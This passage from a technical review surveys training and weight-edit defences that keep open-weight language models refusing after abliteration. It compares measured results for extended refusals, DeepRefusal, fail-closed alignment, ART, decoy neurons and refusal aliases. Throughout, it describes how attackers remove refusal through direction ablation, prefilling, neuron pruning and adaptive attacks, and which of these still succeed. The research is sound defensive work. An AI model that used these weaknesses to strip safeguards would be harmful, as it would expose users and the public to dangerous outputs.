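After abliteration, the original models refused between 14% and 21% of the questions, while the defended models refused more than 90%. The same procedure removed most refusals from the original models, so a weak attack does not explain the difference. A second judge, the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B, gave the defended models similar scores: 90.4% for Llama-2, 94.6% for the 3B model and 89.3% for the 1.5B model.

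However, both judges labelled replies as safe or unsafe rather than counting refusals. A reply that gave the neutral overview but never declined could still be labelled safe, and so could gibberish. The coherence scores give a rough idea of how much gibberish could matter. If every incoherent reply from the defended Llama-2 was counted as a refusal, removing those replies would leave its score at about 82%, still roughly four times the original model's 20.7%. Nobody has made a similar estimate for replies that contain only the overview.

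The table also cannot show that the length of the refusals protected the models, because it compares the defended models only with the originals, not with models trained on short refusals of the same 4,289 prompts. That control could matter a good deal, since a similar one showed much of ReFAT's protection against ablation on Gemma 7B, though little of it on Llama-3 8B.

The same uncertainty applies to the tests against jailbreak prompts, where the defended models also did better. On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate fell from 93.8% to 41.0% for the 3B model and from 90.5% to 44.1% for the 1.5B model. Llama-2's rates were already low, and fell from 8.1% to 1.6% on HarmBench and from 3.7% to 1.3% against role-play prompts.

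### What the defence costs

The defence slightly worsens the measured performance of the model as released. MMLU scores fell by 0.6 to 1.3 points and perplexity rose by 2.1 to 2.6. Refusals also take longer to read.

Less is known about over-refusal. In a catalogue of how researchers have tested abliteration defences, Brugere and colleagues list coherence, perplexity and MMLU as this study's quality measures, but nothing for over-refusal. The harmless half of the training data came from a general instruction set and wasn't chosen to include harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. A model that has learned to refuse all 550 CatQA questions might refuse some of those too. The study did measure coherence, however, which the catalogue shows no earlier study of an abliteration defence had done.

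The larger losses appear only after abliteration, so they affect the attacker. The defended Llama-2 dropped to 41.8 on MMLU, and about one in nine of its replies became incoherent. The defended 1.5B model's perplexity rose from 26.7 to 49.5, meaning the typical probability it gave the correct next token fell from 3.7% to 2.0%. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that the training has intertwined refusal with the model's general abilities, so an attacker cannot remove refusal without harming those abilities. They also tried every candidate direction on every defended model and found that directions that removed more refusal tended to do more damage.

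This explanation fits the 3B model poorly. After abliteration, the model still refused 90.9% of the questions but lost only 0.5 points on MMLU, compared with 1.6 for the undefended version, so there was no sign that its refusals were tied to its knowledge. The damage to the other two models may partly come from how the researchers chose the direction. When no candidate removes much refusal, a rule that picks the most effective one can choose a direction that lowers refusal by a few points by breaking the model.

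### Whether the training disperses refusal

The claim that longer refusals disperse the signal could mean that they spread it across more token positions or across more directions in the residual stream. Only the second would help a model resist abliteration, because the attack removes its direction at every position. A hundred-token refusal that depended on the same direction throughout would be no safer than a short one, and training a model to give longer refusals does not guarantee that it will use more directions.

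The main evidence that the number of directions has grown is that abliteration reduces the distance between harmful and harmless prompts less in the defended models. The researchers measured this distance between the averages, or centroids, of the two groups' final hidden states, after simplifying the states with principal component analysis (which keeps the directions along which the data vary most). Abliteration shrank the distance by 37.8% in the original Qwen2.5 1.5B and by 13.4% in the defended one. The other two models showed the same pattern.

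Delaying the refusal could be enough to produce this result. The final hidden state at the end of a prompt determines the first token of the reply. In an ordinary model, harmful prompts lead to "I'm sorry" and harmless ones to an answer. Abliteration makes the model begin an answer in both cases, which should bring the two centroids closer together. The defended model starts its reply to a harmful prompt with an overview, so there is no opening refusal for the edit to remove, and the centroids may move much less. Refusal could survive for a similar reason. A direction estimated where the overview begins may have little to do with the decision to decline several sentences later, and that decision could still depend on a single direction that the edit did not remove.

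Even without this complication, a distance cannot count directions. Suppose that the centroids are a distance D apart and that the removed direction has a cosine similarity of c with the line between them. Projecting out the direction leaves a distance of

D√(1 − c²).

If abliteration were a single projection at the last layer, a reduction of 37.8% would mean that c was about 0.78, and a reduction of 13.4% would mean that it was 0.50. These values are only illustrative, because the edit acts on every layer and later layers respond to it. Still, the smaller reduction could simply mean that the attack removed a less relevant direction. The remaining separation between the centroids could lie along one other direction or along hundreds.

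Averaging also hides the spread within a group. For example, two harmful prompts might have activations, measured from the harmless average, of (4, 0) and (4, 0) in one model and (4, 4) and (4, −4) in another. Both pairs average (4, 0), so the distance between the harmful and harmless centroids is 4 in both models, even though the activations lie along one direction in the first model and span two in the second.

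Stable rank distinguishes these models. It is the sum of the squares of all the entries, divided by the largest part of that sum that any single direction accounts for. In the first model both numbers are 32, so the stable rank is 1. In the second, the sum is 64 and no direction accounts for more than 32, so the stable rank is 2. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) reports a stable rank of only about 1 to 3 for refusal in OLMo-2 1B, measured with 60 prompts at a time. This supports the idea that ordinary refusal training leaves a concentrated signal.

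### Varied openings as a rival explanation

Labunets attributes the concentration to the first token of the refusals, not to their length. If every refusal in the training data begins with the same token, each example pushes the activations in much the same way. The stable rank of the list of first tokens is 1 divided by the share of the most common one. It is 1 if all the refusals begin with "I", 2 if half do, and 10 if ten openings are equally common. The model's existing predictions and its other layers distort this signal as it passes back through the network, but the stable rank of the resulting changes still tended to rise with the number of openings.

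In the most controlled test, Labunets trained versions of OLMo-2 1B to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions. The refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens, depending on the version. Labunets compared the versions at the first point where each refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the stable rank was generally higher and ablating one direction removed fewer refusals.

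This could explain Abu Shairah and colleagues' results, because an overview begins with the topic. Their sample reply to a question about phishing opens with "Email spoofing", and a reply about diaries or explosives would open differently. Extended refusals therefore vary the first token as well as adding length. If the variety provides the protection, a developer could get much of it from short refusals with different openings. Two more training sets would help settle this, one of long refusals that all begin with the same words and one of short refusals with varied openings.

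Labunets's evidence is also limited. It comes from one small model fine-tuned on only 40 questions, and the activations were again taken from the start of the reply. Labunets left attacks on several directions for later work and doubts that varied refusals alone would be a complete defence.

### Attacks and risks not yet tested

Abu Shairah and colleagues removed one direction at a time from each model, as abliteration usually does. This is a lenient test of a defence meant to spread refusal over many directions. Wollschläger and colleagues' results on Gemma 2 2B suggest that a model that still refuses after losing one direction may stop refusing after losing several. Brugere and colleagues make the related point that the evaluation relies on the same kind of estimate as the original attack.

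The tests also did not include an adaptive attacker, who would know how the developer had trained the model and adjust the attack to it. The 70% coherence floor further limits which attacks count. A floor is sensible because a model that mostly produces gibberish is of little use, but the cut-off is arbitrary, and someone who can generate many replies might accept a lower one. In the defended 1.5B model, the floor ruled out every candidate direction from two of the token positions. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the defence works on the much larger open models now available.

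No independent group appears to have replicated the result. Brugere and colleagues retrained and attacked seven defences in 2026, but extended refusal was not among them. Their catalogue lists no repeated training runs with different random seeds for the original study, so the variation between runs is unknown.

The neutral overview carries its own risk, because the user receives it even when the refusal works as intended. An overview is harmless when the request concerns a diary, but when it concerns a weapon, explaining the subject before declining could reveal something useful. The defended model also has to write its own overviews for prompts that GPT-4o never saw. It is somewhat reassuring that the judges labelled most of the full replies safe, but the researchers do not report scoring the overviews separately or comparing them with what a short refusal would have revealed.

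## Training refusal to survive repeated ablation

Three methods developed after ReFAT also remove the refusal signal during training. DeepRefusal removes one fixed direction at random points in the network. Fail-closed alignment keeps a growing list of directions and removes them all. Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) imitates the weight edit at the layer where it would do the most damage.

### DeepRefusal: one direction, removed at random

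Xie and colleagues introduced DeepRefusal in September 2025. Before training starts, they select one refusal direction from many candidates, using Arditi and colleagues' method. During fine-tuning, they ablate this direction r̂ according to the rule

h → h − Q M r̂(r̂ᵀh)

Q is a random 0 or 1 for a whole layer, and M is a random 0 or 1 for each token position in that layer. Each equals 1 half the time, so an activation loses its refusal component about a quarter of the time. Because the affected layers and positions change each time, the model can refuse reliably only if it can restore the refusal component at many layers and positions.

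The training also covers prefilling, an attack in which someone writes a compliant opening for the model's reply and lets the model continue. Some training examples start with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. Training used 2,000 harmful prompts and took about 45 minutes on one high-end processor.

The table gives attack success rates as percentages. The researchers tried ablating both the original model's refusal direction and one newly measured in the model under attack. The control used the same training examples, including the harmful openings, but no ablation.

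| Model | Training | Original direction ablated | New direction ablated | Prefilled reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | None | 92.5 | 92.5 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | Control | 76.6 | 77.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | DeepRefusal | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2 7B | None | 90.4 | 90.4 | 30.1 |
| Llama-2 7B | Control | 16.3 | 80.6 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 36.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 7B | None | 78.9 | 78.9 | 17.5 |
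| Gemma 7B | Control | 76.6 | 77.4 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 7B | DeepRefusal | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On Llama-3 and Gemma, ablation almost stopped working, and the control shows that the extra refusal examples don't explain this. The defence was weaker on Llama-2, where ablating the original direction never succeeded but ablating the newly measured one succeeded on 36.9% of requests. Critics had suspected this weakness in ReFAT. The model had learned to refuse without the direction used in training, but measuring the direction again revealed part of what had replaced it.

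Xie and colleagues summarise their results as a cut of about 95% in attack success across jailbreak prompts and ablation, a figure Young repeats. For ablation with a newly measured direction, the relative cut was almost 100% on Llama-3 and Gemma but only 59% on Llama-2, and they report no figure for Mistral 7B. Harmful requests disguised as code still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral.

### Why the direction stays fixed

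Xie and colleagues fixed the refusal direction because recomputed directions were unstable. When training removes the wrong direction, the model keeps its usual refusal signal, so training doesn't push it to develop another. On Llama-3, the attack success rate under ablation was 75.8% with recomputed directions and 0.2% with the fixed direction. Using a separate direction for each layer gave 77.4%.

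The comparison may overstate the case against updating the direction. Prefilling attacks succeeded 76.2% of the time against the updated version and 3.0% against the control, which used no ablation, so something other than an unstable direction may have gone wrong in that run. ReFAT also used updated directions and still protected Llama-3 well against ablation, though it was tested with different prompts and judges.

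Ablating the direction more often during training makes the model more resistant to ablation but also increases over-refusal. In a separate set of runs on Llama-3, ablation still succeeded on 73.5% of requests with both probabilities at 0.3, on 3.3% at 0.5, and on none at 1. Over-refusal rose from 20% with no ablation during training to 28.5% at 0.5 and 49.5% at 1. Llama-3's MMLU score hardly changed under DeepRefusal, but its MT-Bench score fell from 6.89 to 5.94. The control lost about two thirds as much, so most of that loss probably comes from the fine-tuning data.

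Coalson and Hong later measured a larger increase in over-refusal. On XSTest, DeepRefusal lowered compliance from 98% to 70% for Llama-3 8B and from 98% to 34% for Gemma 2 2B.

### Fail-closed alignment: removing every earlier direction

An electric lock fails open if a power cut unlocks the door, and fails closed if the door stays locked. Coalson and Hong argue that ordinary chat models fail open. Even if a model has several refusal directions, losing one is usually enough to stop it refusing. Their method, fail-closed alignment (February 2026), tries to make the remaining directions sufficient. It repeats four steps:

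1. Search for a direction whose removal stops the current model refusing. The search is the gradient-based one developed by Wollschläger and colleagues, and it starts from the difference in means.
2. Add this direction to the list of those found in earlier rounds.
3. Ablate everything on the list, at every layer and token position, while the model processes harmful requests.
4. Adjust the weights so that the model refuses these requests anyway, while its replies to harmless requests stay close to the original model's.

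Removing several directions takes some care, because they are rarely at right angles. Take the activation (3, 2, 1) and the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Removing the first direction leaves (0, 2, 1). Removing the second from that result leaves (−0.96, 0.72, 1), which has a component along the first direction again. Coalson and Hong avoid this by replacing the list with perpendicular directions that cover the same space, here (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Removing both leaves (0, 0, 1). In general, the operation after k rounds is

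h → h − Q_k Q_kᵀh

where the columns of the matrix Q_k are the perpendicular directions. Training then minimises

L = E[−log P(refusal | harmful request, all k directions ablated)] + λ E[KL(original model ‖ trained model) on harmless requests]

The first term is large when the model fails to refuse with the listed directions removed. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, summed over the tokens of a harmless reply, so it penalises any drift from the original model's answers. The weight λ balances safety against usefulness. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, raising λ from 0 to 2 increased compliance with harmless requests from 40.8% to 94.5%, while attack success on jailbreak prompts rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. Coalson and Hong chose λ = 1.

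Training ran for ten rounds. The final model is the version that best resisted jailbreaks on 50 separate prompts, so it may come from a round before the tenth. On Gemma 2 2B, most of the improvement came by the seventh round.

### Results against prompts and ablation

The main aim was to resist jailbreak prompts. Across five models with 2 billion to 14 billion parameters, the average success rate of six attacks fell from about 28% to 1.6%. Latent adversarial training (LAT) reduced it to 2.1%, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The fail-closed models were more useful, complying with 88.5% of harmless requests on average, compared with 77.6% for LAT. But compliance on XSTest fell from 72% to 46% for Llama-2 7B and from 100% to 76% for Gemma 2 9B.

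Coalson and Hong also tested ablation on four of the models. In each pair in the next table, the first number is the attack success rate after ablating a difference-in-means direction, and the second is the rate after ablating a direction found by gradient search. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) never ablates a refusal direction. Coalson and Hong left out ReFAT because they could not reliably reproduce its published results.

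| Model | No defence | CAT | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 66.5 / 63.5 | 0.0 / 3.5 | 1.0 / 2.5 | 1.5 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 92.0 / 93.0 | 0.0 / 13.5 | 16.0 / 37.5 | 0.0 / 17.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.0 / 93.0 | 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 22.0 | 0.0 / 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0 / 44.0 | 0.0 / 25.0 | 9.0 / 6.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

The fail-closed models had the lowest average, 2.5%, but CAT came close at 5.5% and did slightly better on Llama-3. CAT's result counts somewhat against the theory that protection requires several refusal directions. Over-refusal may explain part of CAT's score, because its version of Llama-3 complied with only 18% of the XSTest requests. A model that refuses almost anything alarming can lose more of its tendency to refuse before it becomes dangerous. The fail-closed Llama-3 complied with 92% of the requests and resisted ablation about as well.

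With a difference-in-means direction, Coalson and Hong got 16.0% for DeepRefusal on Llama-3 and 1.0% on Llama-2, whereas Xie and colleagues had originally reported 0.2% and 36.9%. Coalson and Hong used the published models where these existed and otherwise retrained them with the official code. Differences this large suggest that the choice of direction, prompts and judge can matter as much as the defence, so a gap of a few points between two methods doesn't mean much.

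In a further test on Llama-3, ablating all ten training directions together raised attack success from 0% to only 1%. The researchers had also trained a comparison version, ablating only the newest direction in each round. That version could still rely on older directions during training, and ablating its ten directions together raised attack success to 97%.

The 1% result shows that the model no longer depends on any of the ten training directions, but not that it can withstand the loss of a different one. In the ablation table, a single searched direction reached 17.0% on the fail-closed Llama-3, far more than the ten training directions combined. The 17.0% is the more relevant figure because an attacker would have only the finished model and would estimate directions from it.

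Attackers can also remove refusal from a downloaded model without ablation. Earlier studies did this by switching off a small share of the model's neurons, the individual units inside a layer. Coalson and Hong repeated this attack on four models. In three of the undefended ones, attack success reached at least 85% while general accuracy fell by less than 8%. The attack also worked on the fail-closed models, but accuracy had to fall by about 19% before attack success first passed 85%.

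Prefilling remains a serious weakness, succeeding on 83.5% to 87.5% of requests to the fail-closed Llama-3, depending on the length of the opening. It was much less successful against the other models, and its average success rate across all five fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Anyone who runs a model privately can write the start of its reply, so a released Llama-3 that resists ablation but not prefilling offers little protection. DeepRefusal resisted prefilling much better because it trains on harmful openings.

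### ART and the defences against harmful fine-tuning

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that other researchers' defences against harmful fine-tuning did not stop simple methods of removing refusal. These methods raised the attack success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

Tampering attack resistance (TAR) simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and teaches the model to keep preferring refusals afterwards. SEAM makes the model lose general ability if someone fine-tunes it on harmful examples. Both leave most of the model's harmful knowledge in place. Abliteration can expose this knowledge without further training, so it doesn't trigger the loss of ability that SEAM builds in, and it isn't the kind of attack that TAR trains the model to resist.

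The rates of 16% to 96% are higher than a single edited model would give, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of dozens of edited versions of the model answered it. One TAR model answered 29% of HarmBench requests before any attack, so not every starting rate was below 10%. The paper gives the success rate of abliteration on that model as 33% in one table and 77% in another, although both appear to describe the same test.

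TAR usually resisted better than SEAM, but it lowered Llama-3.1 8B's MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4, while SEAM lowered it only to 63.0.

Kuo and colleagues proposed ART as a first step towards closing the gap. During training, they compute a refusal direction for every layer and simulate abliterating each layer separately. They pick the layer whose edit makes harmful answers most likely, and repeat the choice every ten training steps. Training then minimises

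L = −log C_edited(harmful answers) + 2 C_unedited(safe responses)

C is cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, so it rises as the model gives a text lower probability. The first term makes harmful answers less likely in the edited model. It uses the logarithm of C, so further increases matter less as C grows, and a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 4 to 8. The second term keeps safe responses likely in the unedited model.

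ART has a weaker training objective than DeepRefusal or fail-closed alignment, which both train the model to refuse while the refusal signal is missing. ART only makes particular harmful texts less likely after the edit. It does not specify what the edited model should write instead, which could be a refusal, an evasive answer or gibberish. Kuo and colleagues judged whether replies were harmful, but they do not report whether the ART models' replies were coherent after an attack.

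The table shows what ART leaves unprotected in Llama-3.1 8B, giving attack success rates as percentages on BeaverTails, a set of harmful prompts.

| Training | Abliteration | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 76.6 |
| SEAM | 98.0 | 73.4 |
| TAR | 83.0 | 50.4 |
| ART | 65.0 | 76.8 |
| SEAM and ART | 78.0 | 73.6 |
| TAR and ART | 67.0 | 43.0 |

ART cut the success of abliteration by 34 percentage points but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave the best overall result, though abliteration still succeeded on two thirds of requests. TAR's rate here is 83.0%, but Kuo and colleagues report 26% for the same kind of model on BeaverTails in their main experiment, which used a different judge. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

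ART did more for the much smaller Gemma 3 1B, where it lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%. Prefilling the opening of the edited model's response raised the rate to 67%. The ART model also refused 11% of ordinary, harmless instructions, none of which the original model had refused. Brugere and colleagues have since retested ART alongside other defences.

### Whether the training adds directions

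These methods might protect a model by creating additional refusal signals, so that losing one matters less, or by moving a single signal away from its original direction. Moving the signal would stop an attacker who reuses the original model's direction, but not one who measures it again after the training. DeepRefusal's results on Llama-2 partly fit this second explanation, because attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time with the original direction and 36.9% of the time with a newly measured one.

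*Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined adversarial safety training in one 7-billion-parameter model. According to Young, who cites the study, refusal shifted to an earlier layer but remained low-dimensional.

Such shifts can also occur without safety training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can change the layer and token position at which researchers find the refusal direction. In a Llama-2 7B fine-tuned on medical data, adding the original model's direction at the new layer restored safety most effectively. Because the old direction could still cause refusal, the change in location is poor evidence that the model had developed a new refusal mechanism.

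The fail-closed results are hard to explain if each round of training simply replaced one refusal direction with another, because the older directions should then have stopped working by the end. Coalson and Hong added each direction separately to the finished Llama-3 while it answered harmless instructions. Five of the ten directions reduced compliance below 80%, and three of those reduced it below 10%. Six directions reduced compliance below 80% in Gemma 2 2B, and four did in Gemma 2 9B.

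Jailbreak prompts also affected these directions unequally. In Llama-3, prompts generated by a genetic algorithm and those rewritten by a second model weakened the first two directions by 53% to 58%, but the next three by only 25% to 45%. The directions are therefore at least partly separate.

The number of directions the training added is less certain. Coalson and Hong do not report the same count for the original models, and Wollschläger and colleagues had already found several refusal directions in ordinary Llama-3 and Gemma 2 models. The method also accepts a new direction even if it differs only very slightly from a combination of the earlier ones. Directions six to ten were almost inactive on harmful prompts, so ten rounds did not produce ten working signals. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have built refusal in a non-linear form that no direction captures, but they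 did not test this.

The number of directions that can trigger refusal matters less than whether the model can refuse without the ones already found, which the fail-closed objective rewards. The version that ablated one direction at a time also had five directions that could each push compliance below 80%, yet it stopped refusing almost completely once it lost all ten. The fail-closed model had a similar number and kept refusing.

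The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. Adversarial training does not necessarily spread refusal across several signals, and a model may well rely on one if its training doesn't push it to maintain more. Repeated ablation does push it to, and in Llama-3 it clearly made refusal more redundant. We don't know how far that redundancy extends, because Coalson and Hong removed the training directions together but tested newly estimated ones only one at a time.

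## Defences that mislead the attacker's estimate

ReFAT, extended refusals and repeated ablation all change how a model refuses. A developer can also leave refusal unchanged and interfere with the difference in means, the measurement abliteration depends on. If something other than refusal dominates that difference, attackers will remove the wrong direction and the model will keep refusing.

Three methods published in August and September 2026 work this way. (*Fool's Gold* (2026) belongs to a different approach, in which a model gives false answers once someone has removed its refusals.)

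### Decoy neurons

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (DDO; Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) adds a second, much larger signal that appears on the same prompts as refusal. It does this by rewriting a few neurons in the model's MLPs. In the models tested, each neuron takes two dot products with the incoming activation, passes one through a smooth gate and multiplies the results. It then scales a fixed vector by this product and adds it to the residual stream. DDO picks the neurons with the shortest output vectors, which write very little, so losing their original function does little harm. On Llama-3 8B it rewrites nine neurons, one of the thousands in each of layers 6 to 14.

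The rewritten neuron reads a, the component of its input along the refusal direction r̂. Muhamed and colleagues estimate r̂ from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The neuron then writes

s · βa²σ(βa) · u

to the residual stream. Here u is the decoy direction, a vector of length one at right angles to r̂, and s and β are positive numbers that set the strength of the signal. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from nearly 0 for very negative x to nearly 1 for large positive x.

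The middle factor, βa²σ(βa), makes the decoy depend on the prompt. With Llama-3's β of 1.3, the factor is 0.4 when a is −2, 0.2 when a is 0.5, 4.8 when a is 2, and 20.7 when a is 4. Prompts with a large positive refusal component, which are mostly harmful, therefore produce a large decoy, and other prompts produce a small one. Because of this difference, subtracting the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful prompts does not cancel the decoy out.

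### What the decoy does to the estimate

Suppose that the difference in means is one part refusal and ten parts decoy, or (1, 10). Its length is about 10.05, so the estimated direction is (0.10, 0.995), and its overlap with the true refusal direction (1, 0) is about 0.10. Now take an activation of (1, 0), which has a refusal component and no decoy. Its component along the estimate is 0.10, and ablation leaves

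(1, 0) − 0.10 × (0.10, 0.995) = (0.99, −0.10).

The attacker has removed about 1% of the refusal component.

This result requires some refusal signal to arrive without a matching amount of decoy. An activation of (1, 10) would lie exactly along the estimate, so ablation would remove all of it, including the refusal component. A linear decoy has this weakness because it is always the same multiple of the refusal component. When Muhamed and colleagues tried one on Llama-3 and measured the direction again in the defended model, ablation still succeeded on 92% of requests. DDO's gate avoids the fixed proportion by making the decoy grow roughly with the square of a. The decoys' position probably helps too. In Llama-3 they are in layers 6 to 14, but layers as late as 31 contribute to refusal, and any refusal signal those later layers add has no new decoy attached.

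The researchers also prove an upper limit on the overlap. For a single direction, it amounts to

overlap ≤ refusal signal / (decoy strength − strength of everything else),

where all three quantities refer to the difference between harmful and harmless activations. In the example, refusal is the only thing present besides the decoy, so the limit is 1/(10 − 1) = 0.11, just above the true value of 0.10. The proof assumes that the decoys are at right angles to everything that causes refusal, whereas DDO only keeps them at right angles to one estimated direction per layer. The limit also applies to a single measurement, not to an attacker who measures repeatedly. And it concerns the overlap between directions, which does not by itself determine how often the attacked model complies.

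One strong decoy may not be enough against an attacker who removes several directions. But a decoy that is too strong would disrupt the model, so several decoys have to share a limited total strength. If the squares of their strengths must add up to 100, one decoy can have a strength of 10, while four equal ones have 5 each. The limit on the overlap then rises from 0.11 to 1/(5 − 1) = 0.25. Tests on Llama-3 showed the same trade-off. With four decoy neurons per layer instead of one, the attack success rate rose from 10% to 27% for single-direction ablation but fell from 5% to 2% for an attack that removed many directions. The four neurons also have to read slightly different directions, because decoys that always grow and shrink together act as a single decoy.

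### Finding decoys that work

A decoy at right angles to refusal does not automatically dominate the estimate. Random decoys lowered attack success on Llama-3 only from 85.1% to 72.3%. Muhamed and colleagues therefore adjust the decoy directions by gradient descent, keeping the rest of the model fixed. They minimise a weighted sum of four terms:

1. The refusal term is large when the defended model gives a low probability to a refusal of a harmful prompt.
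2. The retention term is the KL divergence between the original and defended models on harmless prompts, so it discourages side effects.
3. The confusion term simulates the attack. It measures the difference in means in the current defended model, ablates it and penalises any resulting change in the model's output.
4. The first-token term penalises a reply to a harmful prompt if "Sure" or "Here" is more likely than "I" or "Sorry" as its opening.

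Without the fourth term, the optimisation could produce replies that agree to help and then refuse. Such replies are fragile, because a model that has started to comply may well continue. Attack success rose from 1.8% to 41.8% without the fourth term, to 43.2% without the confusion term, and to 22.4% without the retention term.

The last step is to write the decoys into the weights, either by overwriting the chosen neurons or by adding the decoy to what they already do. Neither method works on every model. Overwriting gave an attack success rate of 2% on GLM-4 9B and 42% on Mistral 7B, while adding gave 48% on GLM-4 and 0% on Mistral. On Gemma 2 9B, overwriting broke the model's output. The researchers found no rule that predicts which method will work better, so a developer has to try both.

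### Results against standard and stronger attacks

The table compares DDO on Llama-3 8B with three defences that require training. Circuit Breakers and RepBend train a model to distort its internal representations of harmful requests. The attack success rates are percentages averaged over three judges, except in the adaptive column, which gives each defence's worst result according to one judge. The last column is the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answers before any attack.

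| Defence | Standard ablation | Heretic | Adaptive attacker | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | 73 | 94.8 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 | 60.4 |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 | 95.6 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 | 98.4 |
| DDO, one decoy per layer | 1.8 | 18.0 | not reported | 91.6 |
| DDO, eight varied decoys | 0.1 | 22.7 | 65 | 94.0 |

DDO did about as well as the best trained defences against standard ablation. Against Heretic, the more realistic test because people already use it, DDO lowered attack success from 88.7% to 18.0%. RepBend did much better, at 1.3%. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that a small edit is easier to work around than training, which spreads refusal over many weights. ReFAT had almost no effect against Heretic, which strengthens the suspicion that its protection depends on how the attacker estimates the direction.

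An adaptive attacker's highest success rate was 65% against DDO, compared with 58% against RepBend and 73% against the undefended model. Against a separately tuned version of DDO, it was 75%. However, these attacks also lowered the quality of the model's answers. The DDO model scored 6.17 out of 10 on MT-Bench after the 65% attack, while the undefended model scored 7.47 after the 73% attack. The tuned version's score fell to 2.95 after the 75% attack, leaving a model of little use. In another series of attacks on the one-decoy version, the strongest succeeded on 79% of requests, practically the same as the 80% for the undefended model.

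DDO held up better in two other tests. The attack success rate stayed between 6% and 12% as the number of prompts in each group rose from 32 to 1,024, so the decoy shifts the estimate consistently and more data will not average out the shift. Attempts to find and disable the rewritten neurons raised attack success to 17% at most.

DDO also lowered the success rate of standard ablation in five other model families, from between 66.5% and 90.7% to 8% or less. The Heretic and adaptive results cover only Llama-3. Mistral's fall from 86.3% to 0% does not show that its refusals survived, because DDO seems to have changed how the model responds even without an attack. Without one, the share of its replies to harmful requests that contained a refusal phrase fell from 58% to 18%, yet the share that the judges rated as harmful also fell, from 41% to 6%. Many replies were apparently neither stock refusals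 nor harmful answers.

### Replacing the refusal signal with an alias

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, moves the refusal signal instead of adding a larger one beside it. The method, AMRA, edits the matrices that write to the residual stream. Where they would have written along the refusal direction, they now write a random vector, the alias. With a single refusal direction r̂ and a single alias a, the edit is

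W → (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)W + a r̂ᵀW.

The first term is ordinary abliteration. The second takes the amount that abliteration removes and writes it along the alias direction a. For example, if refusal lies along (1, 0, 0) and the alias is (0, 0, 1), a matrix that would have added (3, 2, 0) to the stream adds (0, 2, 3) instead.

The alias would not trigger refusal in later layers, so Truong also edits every later matrix that reads from the stream. Truong records activations with and without the first edit, then fits a correction that maps the altered activations back to the originals. The correction covers only the directions in which the altered activations vary most, 8 for Llama-3 8B and 16 for Gemma 2 9B. The match is therefore approximate, and the edit can disturb behaviour unrelated to refusal.

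The table gives a refusal score before and after standard abliteration, and two capability scores, as percentages, for the models before abliteration.

| Model | Score before | Score after | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, original | 10.03 | 5.69 | 69.1 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3 8B, AMRA | 10.24 | 7.85 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 7.12 | −16.01 | 74.1 | 56.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AMRA | 7.20 | −1.31 | 69.3 | 33.6 |

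AMRA raised the score after abliteration by 2.16 points on Llama-3 and 14.70 on Gemma. (*LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases*, another version of Truong's work, reports the same gains but names the first model as Llama-3.1 8B.) Truong does not define the score, which is not a percentage. It may be the logarithm of how much more likely a refusal is than a compliant reply, like the safety score that Yu and colleagues used. In that case, the undefended Llama-3 would still have been about 300 times as likely to refuse as to comply after abliteration. That is hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' finding that abliteration removed nearly all of the same model's refusals. Either the score measures something else or the attack on Llama-3 was weak, and in both cases the 2.16-point gain is hard to interpret.

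The improvement on Gemma was much larger, but the score stayed below zero, and Truong accepts that the attack still partly succeeded. Even without an attack, the defence lowered Gemma's scores by 4.9 points on MMLU and 22.6 on GSM8K, larger losses than abliteration caused in any model in Young's 2025 study. Truong attributes the losses to the settings chosen for Gemma, which replace four directions per matrix, whereas Llama-3 needed only one.

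Truong tested AMRA against one attack and left stronger ones to future work. AMRA may not withstand them, because other linear edits have failed. When Muhamed and colleagues only rotated the refusal direction in Llama-3, a new measurement recovered it and attacks succeeded on 68% of requests. AMRA may be harder to undo because it uses random aliases across many layers, but it is also a linear edit. Brugere and colleagues have since retested AMRA.

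### Hiding the signal at one layer and restoring it at the next

*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) presents a defence that weakens the refusal signal where an attacker would measure it, then restores it one layer later. The bait, a small addition to one layer, detects the refusal signal and adds a signal in the opposite direction, along with a marker at right angles to refusal. Additions to the next layer reverse the change. For example, the bait might lower a harmful prompt's refusal component from 4 to 1, and the next layer might add back the missing 3. An attacker measuring between the two layers would find a weak signal, but later layers would receive almost the original one. The defence repeats this across a band of 15 to 21 layers, and the finished model is a single ordinary file.

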